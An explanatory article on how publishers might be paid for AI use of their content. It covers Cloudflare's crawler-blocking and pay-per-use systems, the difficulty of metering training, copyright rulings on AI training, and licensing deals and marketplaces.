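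The beta turns these experiments into a common system. Cloudflare gives the division of labour in its September announcement: AI companies report when they use publishers' content, and Cloudflare handles the billing, payouts and reporting. With Ceramic as the buyer, a payment would go roughly as follows:

1. A site's owner agrees to take part.
2. Ceramic returns the site's pages in its search results and records each appearance.
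3. Ceramic reports these uses to Cloudflare.
4. Cloudflare works out what Ceramic owes and bills it.
5. Cloudflare pays the owner and shows how the company used the content.

This spares a small site from signing a contract with every AI company and collecting a few cents from each. If 30 companies each owed a site $2 a month, the owner could receive one payment of $60, less any share Cloudflare keeps. Cloudflare did not say in July what that share would be.

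Buyers may define a use differently. Cloudflare said that AI companies could "bring their payment models" and that it was prepared to support payment per query and payment per result. One search that returns three pages from the same newspaper might count as one use under the first model and three under the second. Owners will need to know which definition a buyer uses before they can compare rates, since $0.002 per query could pay less than $0.001 per result.

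Letting the buyer bring a payment model also gives it more say over the price. Under Pay Per Crawl, the site's owner sets the price. In the July experiments, as PPC Land pointed out, Cloudflare was not deciding what a citation or a search result should be worth, so the rate depended on the AI companies and what owners would accept. An owner who thinks the rate is too low can stay out, but one small site is unlikely to get it changed. Google has been expanding its own licensing scheme, which Davies and Guaglione (2026) call "pay-per-value" in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, and it too has met with some scepticism.

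Ceramic describes itself as a launch partner for Pay Per Use. In July, Cloudflare called Ceramic and You.com "top AI companies", though both answer far fewer questions than ChatGPT or Google. OpenAI, which buys hints from Cloudflare, was not among the July partners.

### The buyer counts its own purchases

The main weakness of Pay Per Use is that the company that owes the money also reports how much it owes. *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (Southern, 2026) describes the system as paying for the uses "that buyers report". A company that reports 4,000 uses of page A instead of 5,000 saves $2 at the assumed rate, and the page's owner may never find out. An honest company can also undercount, for instance if its software fails to recognise two addresses as the same article.

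Cloudflare counts Pay Per Crawl sales itself and says that paying crawlers generate audit logs, which can be checked if a bill looks wrong. But Ceramic answers searches from an index it has already built. It sends no request to the site when it returns a page, so Cloudflare can't count those uses itself.

Owners' own data give them only a little help in checking reported uses. Cloudflare's Attribution Business Insights dashboard shows which pages attract the most AI bots and how many human visitors AI services send back, according to IT Brief New Zealand. An owner could use it to spot some impossible reports. For example, if a company has sent a page 50 visitors but reports only 20 uses, one of the figures is wrong. But if the company fetched the page once and sent no visitors, it could have used the page 5,000 times or not at all. Ceramic's results go to software, so they may produce very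 few visitors however often a page appears.

In July, Cloudflare did not mention an outside audit of usage. Ceramic says it has completed two audits under SOC 2, an American accounting standard that mostly concerns how service companies protect their customers' data. A Type I audit examines whether a company's controls are suitably designed, and a Type II audit tests whether they worked over a period of time. Neither would normally check whether a search company had paid publishers for every appearance of their content.

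Checking Ceramic's count would be cheap, though. An owner or an auditor could search for an unusual phrase from a page, which a lexical search engine should match, and see whether the page's reported total goes up. If the company left out one appearance in 20 at random, 60 test searches that returned the page would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of revealing at least one omission. At Ceramic's starting price, the 60 searches would cost less than a cent in total.

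This works only if the owner can see an exact total for the page, since an unusual search will never make a list of top queries. It also can't detect every kind of cheating. If a company left out all the searches made by its largest customer, tests from other accounts would find nothing wrong, so an auditor would have to compare the company's reports to publishers with its bills to customers. Ceramic charges customers by the search, so it already has a reason to count searches carefully, and hiding some from publishers would leave a discrepancy between the two sets of records.

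Owners can also cheat by searching for their own pages. A million searches cost $50 at Ceramic's starting price. If each returned a page that earned $0.002, the page's owner would collect $2,000. Ceramic can prevent this by paying less per appearance than a search costs, or by refusing to pay for suspicious searches. If it refuses, it will have a legitimate reason to pay for fewer appearances than occurred, and outsiders will find it harder to tell filtering from underpayment. Ceramic might also filter out the owner's test searches.

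Self-reporting still has some value, because Ceramic advertises that it pays publishers and has a reputation to protect. But a small site that earns $60 a month can't afford an accountant to examine 30 companies' records. Cloudflare could examine them for all sites together, and would be well placed to demand the right to audit as a condition of joining.

### Why training is harder to meter

A search engine can count uses because it retrieves identifiable pages. It can record the query, the address of each page it returned and the time. With an answer engine, it may be harder to measure how much each page contributed to an answer, but there is at least a short list of candidate pages.

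Training produces no such list. A developer splits its text into small pieces and has the model predict each piece from those before it. After each batch of predictions, software adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of them, to reduce the errors slightly. Later batches adjust the same parameters, so no particular set of them corresponds to one magazine article. The model draws on what it learned from the whole collection whenever it writes an answer.

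A developer could measure a page's contribution by retraining the model without that page and comparing the answers, but retraining for every page would be far too expensive a way to calculate payments. If a small model costs $1,000 to train and has learned from a million pages, testing each page would cost $1 billion. Researchers can estimate a page's influence without retraining, but an estimate is a weak basis for a bill when the seller can't check it.

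Even unlimited computing power would not determine who deserves the money. Suppose 500 websites report the result of an election. Removing any one of them would not change the model's answer, so each site's measured contribution is zero, even though the model could not report the result if all 500 were removed. One could divide the credit equally or give it all to the site that published first, but that choice depends on what is fair, which cannot be measured.

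Developers can count training runs more easily than appearances in answers, and Human Native's video licence required them to count training runs. Such a licence does not require anyone to trace an answer back to a page, but it does need a contract covering a known collection, and few small websites have one.

Pay Per Use therefore covers only some of the ways AI companies use content. A developer could train a model on an article, never retrieve it again and have nothing to report, even if that training shapes the model's answers for years.

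Some proposals to pay for training data don't require counting uses. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) argues that even a well-functioning licensing market cannot reach most of the content developers train on, because the largest developers make deals with the largest rights holders. It instead proposes a collective payment under European law. This would remove the need to trace each answer to its sources, but somebody would still have to decide how to divide the money.

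Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, would let developers train without asking permission and compensate creators afterwards if their losses exceeded a threshold. The payment would be the difference between what a creator earns and what they would have earned had the AI never existed. *Involuntary Credit* (Brinsa, 2026) objects that a novelist whose income had fallen would need to pay experts to prove the cause before receiving anything. Tax returns can show that a novelist's income fell from $60,000 to $40,000, but not how much of the drop is due to AI and how much to a less popular book.

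## Blocking crawlers that do not pay

An AI company asked to pay for content can compare the price with the cost of getting it another way. Suppose an article is worth ten cents to the company. If its crawler can fetch the article for a hundredth of a cent, the company has no commercial reason to pay more than that. If the site blocks the crawler, and finding and cleaning up a copy from elsewhere would cost two cents, the site can charge up to two cents. It can charge close to ten cents only if there is no usable copy elsewhere.

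Roger Lynch, chief executive of Condé Nast, made a similar argument in Cloudflare's July 2025 press release. He said that stopping AI companies from taking whatever they want for free "opens the door" to deals based on permission. The risk of a lawsuit can also make copying without payment expensive, but how expensive depends on the courts.

### From one switch to three categories

Cloudflare's customers have been able to block all AI crawlers with a single click since July 2024, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls*. On 1 July 2025, the day Pay Per Crawl launched, Cloudflare made blocking the default for new sites, though owners could choose to allow the crawlers when they signed up. Few people change default settings, so the new default probably protected many sites whose owners had never thought about crawlers.

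A single switch doesn't suit everyone, because many owners want some AI traffic. Cloudflare's Jin-Hee Lee gives two examples in Lee, in *Say it once*. A furniture shop may want chatbots to learn about its sofas and recommend them, while a publisher that lives on advertising may want to stay in search results and keep its articles out of training. On 1 July 2026 Cloudflare introduced three categories that every customer can control separately, including those on the free plan. Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots* defines them:

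- **Search** covers crawlers that collect or index content to answer questions about it later.
- **Agent** covers automated visits in real time on a person's behalf, such as a chatbot fetching a page or an AI system operating a browser.
- **Training** covers crawlers that take content to train a model, or to fine-tune one that already exists.

For each category, the owner could allow the bots, block them everywhere, or block them only on pages where Cloudflare detects advertising. Cloudflare treats an advertisement as a sign that the owner made the page for people.

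An owner who blocks only Training may still find an article summarised in a chatbot's answer. Search includes the indexes behind answer engines as well as ordinary lists of links, and retrieval counts as Search if the company answers from a stored index, or as Agent if it fetches the page when someone asks.

Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, a new line in robots.txt that specifies how bots may use a page. The strictest value is a request that bots store nothing, the middle one allows them to index and quote the page with a link back, and the loosest allows them to summarise and reproduce it. Cloudflare adds the middle value to the robots.txt files it manages for customers. The line is only a request, but a bot that abuses it can lose Cloudflare's "Verified" status and the access that goes with it.

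### What Cloudflare blocks by default

Published accounts of the default settings disagree, mainly because Cloudflare announced one set in July and introduced another in September.

The July plan applied only to new domains. From 15 September, Cloudflare would block Training and Agent bots on those sites' pages with advertising, and allow Search bots everywhere. Cloudflare's announcement, as revised on 15 July, and its *New options to manage AI traffic* (2026) both describe the plan this way. The headline of *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Cloudflare as blocking all training bots by default, but the article's text mentions only pages with advertising. Some accounts also included existing sites because Cloudflare's press release extended the plan to free customers who had not changed their settings, according to Search Engine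 Journal's *Cloudflare’s AI Crawler Rules Can Block Googlebot*.

None of these versions took effect. On 21 August Lee announced that new sites would start with no blocks unless their owners ticked a box saying they made money from pages with ads. On 15 September Cloudflare moved existing sites to the new system and added a setting called Disallow AI Training, which refuses crawlers that only collect training data but lets certain search crawlers in. The fullest account of the results is *What changed in Cloudflare on September 15, 2026* by Blaze Commerce, an agency that works for online shops.

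| Site | Search | Training | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, without ads | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| New, funded by ads | Allow | Disallow AI Training | Block on pages with ads |
| Existing, old AI block on | Allow | Disallow AI Training | Block on pages with ads |
| Existing, old AI block off | Allow | Allow | Allow |

Owners who had already set the three categories kept their choices, except that Cloudflare changed "Block" to "Disallow AI Training". *Cloudflare Just Gave AI Training Bots the Middle Finger* (Harper, 2026) describes the same settings for new sites with advertising.

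For those sites, the new default is stricter than the July plan in one way, because it blocks crawlers such as OpenAI's GPTBot from every page, not just pages with ads. But a new site without ads now blocks no crawlers by default, so for most kinds of business Cloudflare has dropped the default block it introduced in 2025.

Some existing sites may also be blocking agents without their owners having chosen to. According to Cloudflare's documentation, the old switch blocked training bots and others that behave like them, but sites that had it on now also block agents on pages with ads. By late November, according to its *Changelog*, Cloudflare had added separate controls for the most widely used personal agents, so an owner can allow one company's agent and block another's.

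About 17% of sites on Cloudflare block AI training and fewer than 1% block search, according to *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026). A developer can still collect training data for free from most of the sites that do not block AI training.

Sites that block crawlers may still not be ready to sell them access. Cloudflare applies blocking rules before Pay Per Crawl, so a training crawler stopped by the default block is refused without being quoted a price. Cloudflare's Bot Preference Sync, which writes a site's settings into its robots.txt file, works on whole categories and can't make an exception for one company. A site owner who wants to let in only the AI developer that has licensed its articles has to turn the feature off and edit the file by hand.

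### Googlebot and the strictest setting

Googlebot, Microsoft's Bingbot and Apple's Applebot each collect pages for both search and AI training. In July Cloudflare planned to apply the strictest setting that matched any of a crawler's purposes. If a site owner allowed Search but blocked Training, Cloudflare would therefore block Googlebot.

Cloudflare intended its rule to remove an advantage that Google has over its rivals. A site can refuse OpenAI's training crawler and still appear in ChatGPT's search, but a site that refuses Googlebot risks disappearing from Google's search results. According to The Next Web, Google has access to roughly twice as much data as rival AI companies. The owner of a legal website complained in Legal Tech Monitor (2026) that opting out of Google's AI training does not guarantee that pages crawled for search will be kept out of training. Cloudflare hoped its rule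 would persuade the companies to use separate crawlers for search and training, according to Campbell (2026), in *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies*.

But the rule would have been very expensive for the sites that used it. If Google paid a tenth of a cent for each page it crawled, a site would earn only about 0.4 cents for each visitor Google sends. Giving up those visitors for that payment would make sense only for a site that earns less than 0.4 cents from each one, and Google had not offered to pay anything.

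Blocking AI crawlers may reduce a site's traffic even if the site still allows Googlebot. PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026) cites research from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School, which found that news publishers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers through robots.txt. AI services send so few visitors that lost referrals can hardly explain a fall that large. The publishers that chose to block may have been losing readers already, or the traffic figures may have included some bots. The same body of research also reports a 23.1% fall in monthly visits, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

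Site owners were worried about Googlebot well before September. In early August, *Report That Cloudflare AI Bot Blocking Prevents Googlebot From Indexing Sites* (Montti, 2026) described an anecdotal claim that blocking training bots had already kept sites out of Google's index. Cloudflare's blocks were not supposed to affect Googlebot then.

On 15 September, the day the strict rule was due to begin, Cloudflare replaced it with a choice:

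| Training setting | Crawlers used only for training | Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Allowed | Allowed |
| Disallow AI Training | Blocked | Allowed, with a request not to train |
| Block on pages with ads | Blocked on those pages | Blocked on those pages |
| Block | Blocked | Blocked |

Owners can still choose the strict rule, shown in the last two rows. They could easily do so by accident, because "Block" has applied to Googlebot only since September. Rijo found that Cloudflare's documentation still described the July plan.

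Cloudflare probably backed down because its customers had more to lose than Google. If 17% of its customers' sites block training, and Cloudflare serves about 21% of all websites, the July rule would have blocked Google from roughly 3.6% of websites. Those sites may be more valuable than average, so Google would have noticed the loss. But each site would have lost most of its search visitors, and many owners would presumably have allowed training to get those visitors back.

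### What Google, Microsoft and Apple agreed to

The three companies kept their combined crawlers. In exchange for access to sites that disallow training, Cloudflare wants operators of such crawlers to meet four conditions, which Lee set out in August:

1. The crawler respects a no-training preference in robots.txt.
2. Site owners can opt out of AI summaries.
3. The operator shows owners which of their pages it made available for training, along with figures on how the site did in search.
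4. The operator can show publicly that refusing training does not harm a site's ordinary search results.

Cloudflare calls qualifying crawlers "Accountable" and has given that label to those of Apple, Google and Microsoft. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presents the result as a model shared with the three companies.

Cloudflare seems to have granted the label partly on trust. *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google and Apple already honour training opt-outs, but that Microsoft does not yet support the robots.txt rule and is aiming to do so in early 2027. Until then, an owner who selects Disallow AI Training lets Bingbot in and publishes a rule that Microsoft does not support. The third condition is also doubtful, because PPC Land reported in late August that no major operator offered page-by-page reports on training.

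Cloudflare can't see what Google does with a page after Googlebot has fetched it. Under the new setting, Cloudflare enforces the owner's wishes against OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers but has to trust Google to follow those wishes. Owners also have to trust OpenAI not to train on pages that its search crawler fetched, so the difference is smaller than it looks. Still, the July plan would have rewarded companies for separating their crawlers, and the September version gives Google little reason to do so.

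AI companies' promises to follow robots.txt also vary in scope. In February 2026, Anthropic promised that all three of its crawlers would obey the file. Two months earlier, OpenAI had removed similar language about ChatGPT-User, reasoning that a fetch requested by a user is not automated crawling. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots, found that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe accessed URLs that sites had disallowed. Some of the fetchers' operators may share OpenAI's view that the file does not apply to user-requested fetches.

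Britain's competition regulator has had a clearer effect on Google. On 3 June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed a binding requirement on how Google treats publishers. That day, Google began testing a control that removes a whole site from AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and AI Mode, its conversational search. In February, a Google executive had described a separate opt-out from AI Overviews as a major engineering project. The main obligations were due to take legal force on 3 December, and controls for individual pages are due in March 2027. Cloudflare did not announce its strict rule until July, so that rule can't have prompted Google's test.

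This control differs from Google-Extended, the label for refusing certain kinds of AI training by Google. Google-Extended does not remove a site from AI Overviews or AI Mode, because Google counts both as part of Search. An owner who wants only ordinary search listings from Google therefore needs both controls.

### Whether Cloudflare becomes a gatekeeper

Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, argues that attempts to stop AI companies are replacing an open web with one of gatekeepers and paywalls, and will concentrate power in the same large technology companies. Pixel Envy's *When All You Have Is a Robots.txt Hammer* quotes Masnick and also regrets the loss of openness, but says he "misses the mark".

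Cloudflare has some of a gatekeeper's powers. It decides which category a crawler belongs to and whether it counts as Verified or Accountable. In July it called a crawler's loss of trusted status across more than 20% of web domains "a deterrent with teeth".

David Buttle points out in Digiday that Cloudflare's 21% share of sites is far short of Google's dominance, which is a good answer to publishers who fear a monopoly. They can change Cloudflare's settings or switch suppliers without losing readers, but they have no substitute for the visitors Google sends.

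A small AI developer can't choose which company protects the sites it wants to crawl. If Cloudflare misclassified a new search engine, the search engine could lose access to a large part of the web and would have to persuade Cloudflare to correct the mistake. *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up* argues that restrictions on crawling will probably hurt smaller and newer developers most, because they can't afford deals with publishers, while the largest companies already hold much of the data.

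The September settlement partly supports this criticism, since three of the world's largest companies got terms that suit crawlers they already had. A start-up can get the same terms, but page-by-page reporting could be a heavy burden. It can avoid the problem by running separate crawlers for search and training, which is probably much easier for a new company than for Google.

### Copies on other sites

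Blocking a crawler on one site doesn't stop it from collecting the same article from another, and many articles appear on several sites. Publishers have struggled for years with low-quality copies and with sites that republish other people's work to sell advertising. This is why Tom Bowman thought charging crawlers might work only if all publishers did it.

A simple calculation supports him. Suppose the publisher blocks crawlers, but other sites carry copies of its article and each decides independently whether to block. The table gives the chance that a developer's crawler can access at least one copy.

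| Copies on other sites | If 90% of those sites block | If 99% block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 50 | 99% | 39% |

Even if nearly every site blocked AI crawlers, they could still collect a widely copied article from a site that didn't. Publishers have less protection than that in practice, since only 17% of Cloudflare's sites block training, and a site that copies articles to sell advertising has little reason to block crawlers. Some operators also run undeclared crawlers, which can get around a block.

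The best reply is that a copy is often a poor substitute. The developer has to find it, check that nobody has altered it and remove anything the copying site has added. A copy may also appear too late for an answer engine that needs the latest football result or share price. Leakage should therefore hurt sales for retrieval less than sales for training, where a month-old article is usually as good as a new one. James Smith's argument that developers will pay to save time and get well-organised data also applies, but more to a large archive than to a single news story.

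Publishers also compete with articles that report the same facts in different words. When one newspaper reveals that a minister is about to resign, others report it within minutes, and a developer that wants only the fact can take it from any of them, even if the first newspaper stops every copy of its own article. A publisher can charge more for work that others can't easily rewrite, such as a long investigation, a set of product tests or a database it keeps up to date.

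## Whether AI developers will pay: courts, direct licences and rival marketplaces

An AI developer has a good reason to pay for content it could copy for free if a court might make it pay more later. How good a reason is uncertain, because US courts haven't settled when a developer needs permission to train a model, and the law is different in Britain and the European Union.

### Lawful copies and pirated ones

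US copyright law permits some copying without the owner's consent, under a rule called fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the copier took and the effect on the work's market. They are more likely to excuse copying that is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that it was fair use for Anthropic to train its Claude models on books. Anthropic had bought and scanned many of the books, which Alsup also allowed. But it had downloaded millions more from pirate websites to keep in a permanent library, and he ruled that this was not fair use.

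Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and another judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. It pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The judge rejected arguments that this was too little, and Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) calls it the largest known settlement of an American copyright case. An engineer had warned James Smith in 2024 about roughly this kind of billion-dollar mistake, although Anthropic did not have to scrap its models.

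The $3,000 is compensation for piracy, not the price of a training licence, and it gives Anthropic no right to use the books in future. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer that buys a second-hand copy for $15 and scans it owes the author nothing more. The ruling therefore gives developers a strong reason to buy books and much less reason to license them.

Web pages are harder to fit into this scheme, because most of them are free to read. Alsup did not have to decide whether a developer gets a lawful copy when its crawler gets past a site's block. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that Canadian news publishers raised a similar question on 19 October 2026, when they sued Anthropic for scraping their sites and getting round technical protections. If they win, a site that blocks crawlers through Cloudflare could have a legal claim against any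 that get in anyway. A site with only a robots.txt file would have a weaker claim, since the file doesn't block access.

Alsup's view of training is also only one judge's. In the same month, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in another case about books, *Kadrey v. Meta*, because the authors had brought too little evidence of harm. He thought other authors might win by showing that AI models flood the market with competing works, a theory known as market dilution. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) points out that neither decision set a nationwide rule.

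### Whether a lost licence fee counts as harm

The most important legal question for a marketplace like Human Native's is whether a court deciding if copying is fair use should count the licence fee an owner didn't receive as harm. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both refused to. Counting the fee assumes that the owner was entitled to it, but a developer owes no fee if the copying is fair.

The opposite view is also reasonable, because if courts ignore the market for training data until it is well established, developers can keep it from becoming established by refusing to pay.

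A federal appeals court took something close to this second view on 29 September 2026, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write short summaries, called headnotes, of the points of law in court decisions. Ross, a start-up that wanted to build a rival search engine, hired a company to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo had a legal question and several passages from decisions, and the company's writers based many of the questions on headnotes. A lower court found that Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes.

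The appeals court agreed that this was not fair use. Ross was aiming a similar product at the same customers, and the court called its use "minimally transformative at best", as TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports.

The parties had also argued about the market for training data. Thomson Reuters pointed out that Ross had paid another company for training material after failing to get a licence, and Ross replied that nobody else had ever used headnotes for AI, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. The lower court had decided in 2025 that harm to a "potential market for AI training data" was enough, as quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). The appeals court agreed, saying that the market for licensing headnotes to train AI "is rapidly developing", as quoted by Mills.

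The Ross ruling is narrower than Mills's conclusion that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The market was one of four factors, Ross was a direct competitor, and its system could only return passages from existing decisions. The judges stressed that theirs was not a generative AI case, though copyright lawyers expect other cases to test its reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The ruling binds federal courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, and Ross has asked the full appeals court to reconsider it.

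Reactions were predictably divided. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the decision a disservice to fair use.

If other courts adopt the reasoning, each licence sold through Cloudflare or a rival marketplace will help owners who haven't sold one, because it is evidence that a licensing market exists.

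### The New York Times against OpenAI

The case that matters most to news sites is still undecided. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news publishers have brought similar claims. Together, their claims cover 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Both sides have asked the judge to rule on fair use without a trial.

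OpenAI argues that training on articles was transformative and that ChatGPT very rarely repeats them. Its expert found 24 word-for-word outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). This is useful evidence about copying, but it doesn't show much about how many readers publishers lose, because a chatbot can paraphrase an article well enough that nobody needs to open it.

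The publishers' reply covers retrieval as well as training. They argue that OpenAI and Microsoft copied whole articles for their original purpose of giving readers the news. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) reports that they also deny that leaving pages on the open web gave permission, since they had objected through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing. So blocking may help a publisher in court even when some crawlers get through.

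The US government supports OpenAI on training. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither side. It told the court that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. Such a ruling would suit many of Cloudflare's customers, because news publishers now worry more about retrieval than about training.

American law normally sets damages of at least $750 per infringed work if the owner chooses not to prove its actual losses. At that rate, damages for 10.8 million works would total $8.1 billion. The total would be far smaller if the judge counted each day's newspaper as one work, so the publishers insist that damages be counted per article. Whoever loses will probably appeal, so developers may face uncertainty for years.

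### Britain and the European Union

Human Native started in Britain, where the written law looks favourable to rights holders. People there may copy works for computer analysis without permission only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed extending this exception to commercial training unless owners opted out, and Smith gave evidence to MPs during the consultation. After strong opposition from musicians and publishers, the government said in March 2026 that this was no longer its preferred option.

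British copyright law does little to restrict AI training done in other countries. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in London but had to drop its main claim about training because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected the argument that the finished model was an illegal copy, because it did not store Getty's pictures. If that ruling is upheld on appeal, a developer can train a model abroad and sell it in Britain without a British licence. A London marketplace such as Human Native therefore depended heavily on American court rulings.

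The EU already has the kind of rule that Britain considered. A 2019 directive lets companies copy works for automated analysis if they have lawful access to them, unless the owner has reserved that right in machine-readable form. Owners who reserve the right can charge for copying that would otherwise be free. The EU's AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training content, which should help owners find out who used their work.

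European courts have only begun to apply copyright law to AI. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics that its models had memorised, and that the copyright exception for automated analysis did not cover memorised text. Denmark's news publishers jointly sued OpenAI in February 2026. According to Oxford's Reuters Institute for journalism research, the publishers allege that OpenAI trained on their content until at least the summer of 2024 and gave them no way to opt out until at least the summer of 2023. If those dates are right, an opt-out system failed to protect publishers in the years when developers were first collecting data.

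### What each outcome does to the value of a licence

The outcomes affect training and retrieval differently. The table shows roughly the most a developer would pay for each kind of licence in the United States.

| If the courts find that | Licence to train | Licence to retrieve |
|---|---|---|
| Training and retrieval are both fair use | The cost of getting and preparing another copy | The cost of getting round a block or finding the facts elsewhere |
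| Only training is fair use | The cost of getting and preparing another copy | What the content adds to answers |
| Neither is fair use | What the content adds to the model | What the content adds to answers |

A licence also works as insurance while the question remains open. Suppose a developer can buy and scan a book for $15, and thinks there is a 10% chance (an invented figure) that a higher court will later make it pay $3,000 for training on it. The expected cost of going without a licence is $315, so a licence could sell for up to about that much. If the Supreme Court then ruled that such training was fair, a licence would be worth only the $15 it saved on buying and scanning the book. If the court ruled the other way, using the book without a licence would cost $3,015, and the developer would have to pay that, buy a licence or leave the book out.

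One court judgment could therefore sharply lower the price of what licensing companies sell. Contracts that also provide better data, or a quick supply of new articles, are less exposed to that risk.

### A few large deals

The largest developers already pay some publishers but seldom disclose how much. The sums below come mostly from press reports. Kahn reported the Axel Springer figure, the Wall Street Journal reported the News Corp and New York Times figures, and Adweek calculated the figure for Dotdash Meredith, an American magazine group now called People Inc.

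| Buyer and publisher | Agreed | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Axel Springer | December 2023 | "Tens of millions of dollars" over three years |
| OpenAI and Dotdash Meredith | May 2024 | At least $16 million a year |
| OpenAI and News Corp | May 2024 | More than $250 million over five years |
| Amazon and the New York Times | May 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year |

The News Corp figure includes both cash and credits for using OpenAI's products. If "tens of millions" means at least $20 million, the four deals total roughly $93 million a year at the low end. Anthropic's settlement equals about 16 years of payments at that rate.

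These deals fit the strategy that Madhav Chinnappa of Human Native had described to Kahn, which is to sign as few deals as possible and only with big media companies. Chinnappa later told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI seemed to be signing one publisher per country, usually the largest, while Google was signing a handful more.

One reason is the fixed cost of each contract, which is also why Human Native planned to pool small archives. Another is that newspapers' coverage overlaps a great deal. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country's biggest newspaper can help answer 80% of questions about the news, and each further newspaper can help with 80% of the remainder. The second adds 16 percentage points and the third about three, but the third takes as much negotiating as the first.

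A large publisher can afford to sue, so a deal with it may remove a legal threat as well as supply articles. News Corp has licensed its content to OpenAI and sued Perplexity. In AdExchanger's *Why News Corp Is Both Suing*, Josh Stinchcomb, chief revenue officer of its subsidiary Dow Jones, said that only a handful of publishers had the leverage for big upfront deals. He thought Cloudflare's system of charging crawlers might be the only way for many of the others to make money, and that it was "better than nothing".

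Almost all of Denmark's news industry, including the public broadcaster, negotiates through a single organisation, so OpenAI can't sign the largest publisher and ignore the smaller ones. It has not signed any of the organisation's members. Karen Rønde, who runs the organisation, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI and Google did not dispute having trained on Danish content but would not pay for it. Acting together has given the publishers a stronger court case, but so far no licence fee. Publishers in a larger market might do better, because Danish is a small language and OpenAI may lose little by waiting.

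### Microsoft's marketplace

Microsoft is trying to buy from more publishers without negotiating a fixed sum with each one. In autumn 2025 two large American publishers told investors they had joined its new marketplace, first Gannett, the owner of USA Today, and then People Inc. on 4 November. The first buyer was Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, according to Digiday's *People Inc. strikes Microsoft AI licensing deal* (2025). Microsoft has since added more publishers, and in February 2026 it said it was bringing in Yahoo as a buyer.

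Publishers earn money when a buyer uses their content. Neil Vogel, People Inc.'s chief executive, called this "a la carte" and contrasted it with the company's "all you can eat" contract with OpenAI, under which OpenAI pays the same amount however much it uses. A fixed fee protects the publisher if its articles are little used, while payment per use gives it a share of any growth but no guaranteed income. Vogel said he was happy with either.

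Microsoft's marketplace doesn't use one flat rate. Jon Roberts, People Inc.'s chief innovation officer, said in Digiday's *People Inc.’s Jon Roberts on the AI licensing boom* that a flat rate would encourage clickbait. A publisher would earn most by producing many cheap pages. Varying the rate avoids that, but somebody has to decide which uses were more valuable, and publishers have not said how Microsoft decides.

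Microsoft has a big advantage over Cloudflare because it runs a popular AI product and can start buying immediately. Cloudflare has no chatbot of its own and must persuade other companies to pay. But Microsoft also runs the market in which it is a leading buyer. If it records Copilot's uses itself, as seems likely, publishers will have to rely on it to report what it owes them, the same problem faced by those who deal with Ceramic.ai.

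### The RSL Collective

Really Simple Licensing, or RSL, began as a way for any site to state its terms. With robots.txt alone, a site owner can only tell crawlers whether they may visit. With RSL, the owner also writes a file that lists who may use the content, for what purpose and at what price, and adds a line to robots.txt that links to it. A site might let search engines index its pages for free, ask for a fee whenever an AI system uses a page in an answer, and refuse AI training.

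The file is only a notice that a crawler can ignore, so a site that wants to enforce its terms needs a service like Cloudflare's or legal action. The file might help in a legal dispute, because a developer that has received a price list will find it harder to argue that the owner silently agreed to free copying. It could also serve as the machine-readable reservation of rights that EU law requires.

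Owners can use the same file to join the RSL Collective, a non-profit launched in September 2025. It plans to offer AI companies a blanket licence to all its members' content for a single price. Members could withdraw particular content, or refuse particular licences, without negotiating contracts themselves. The model comes from music, where societies such as ASCAP license millions of songs to radio stations and divide the royalties among songwriters.

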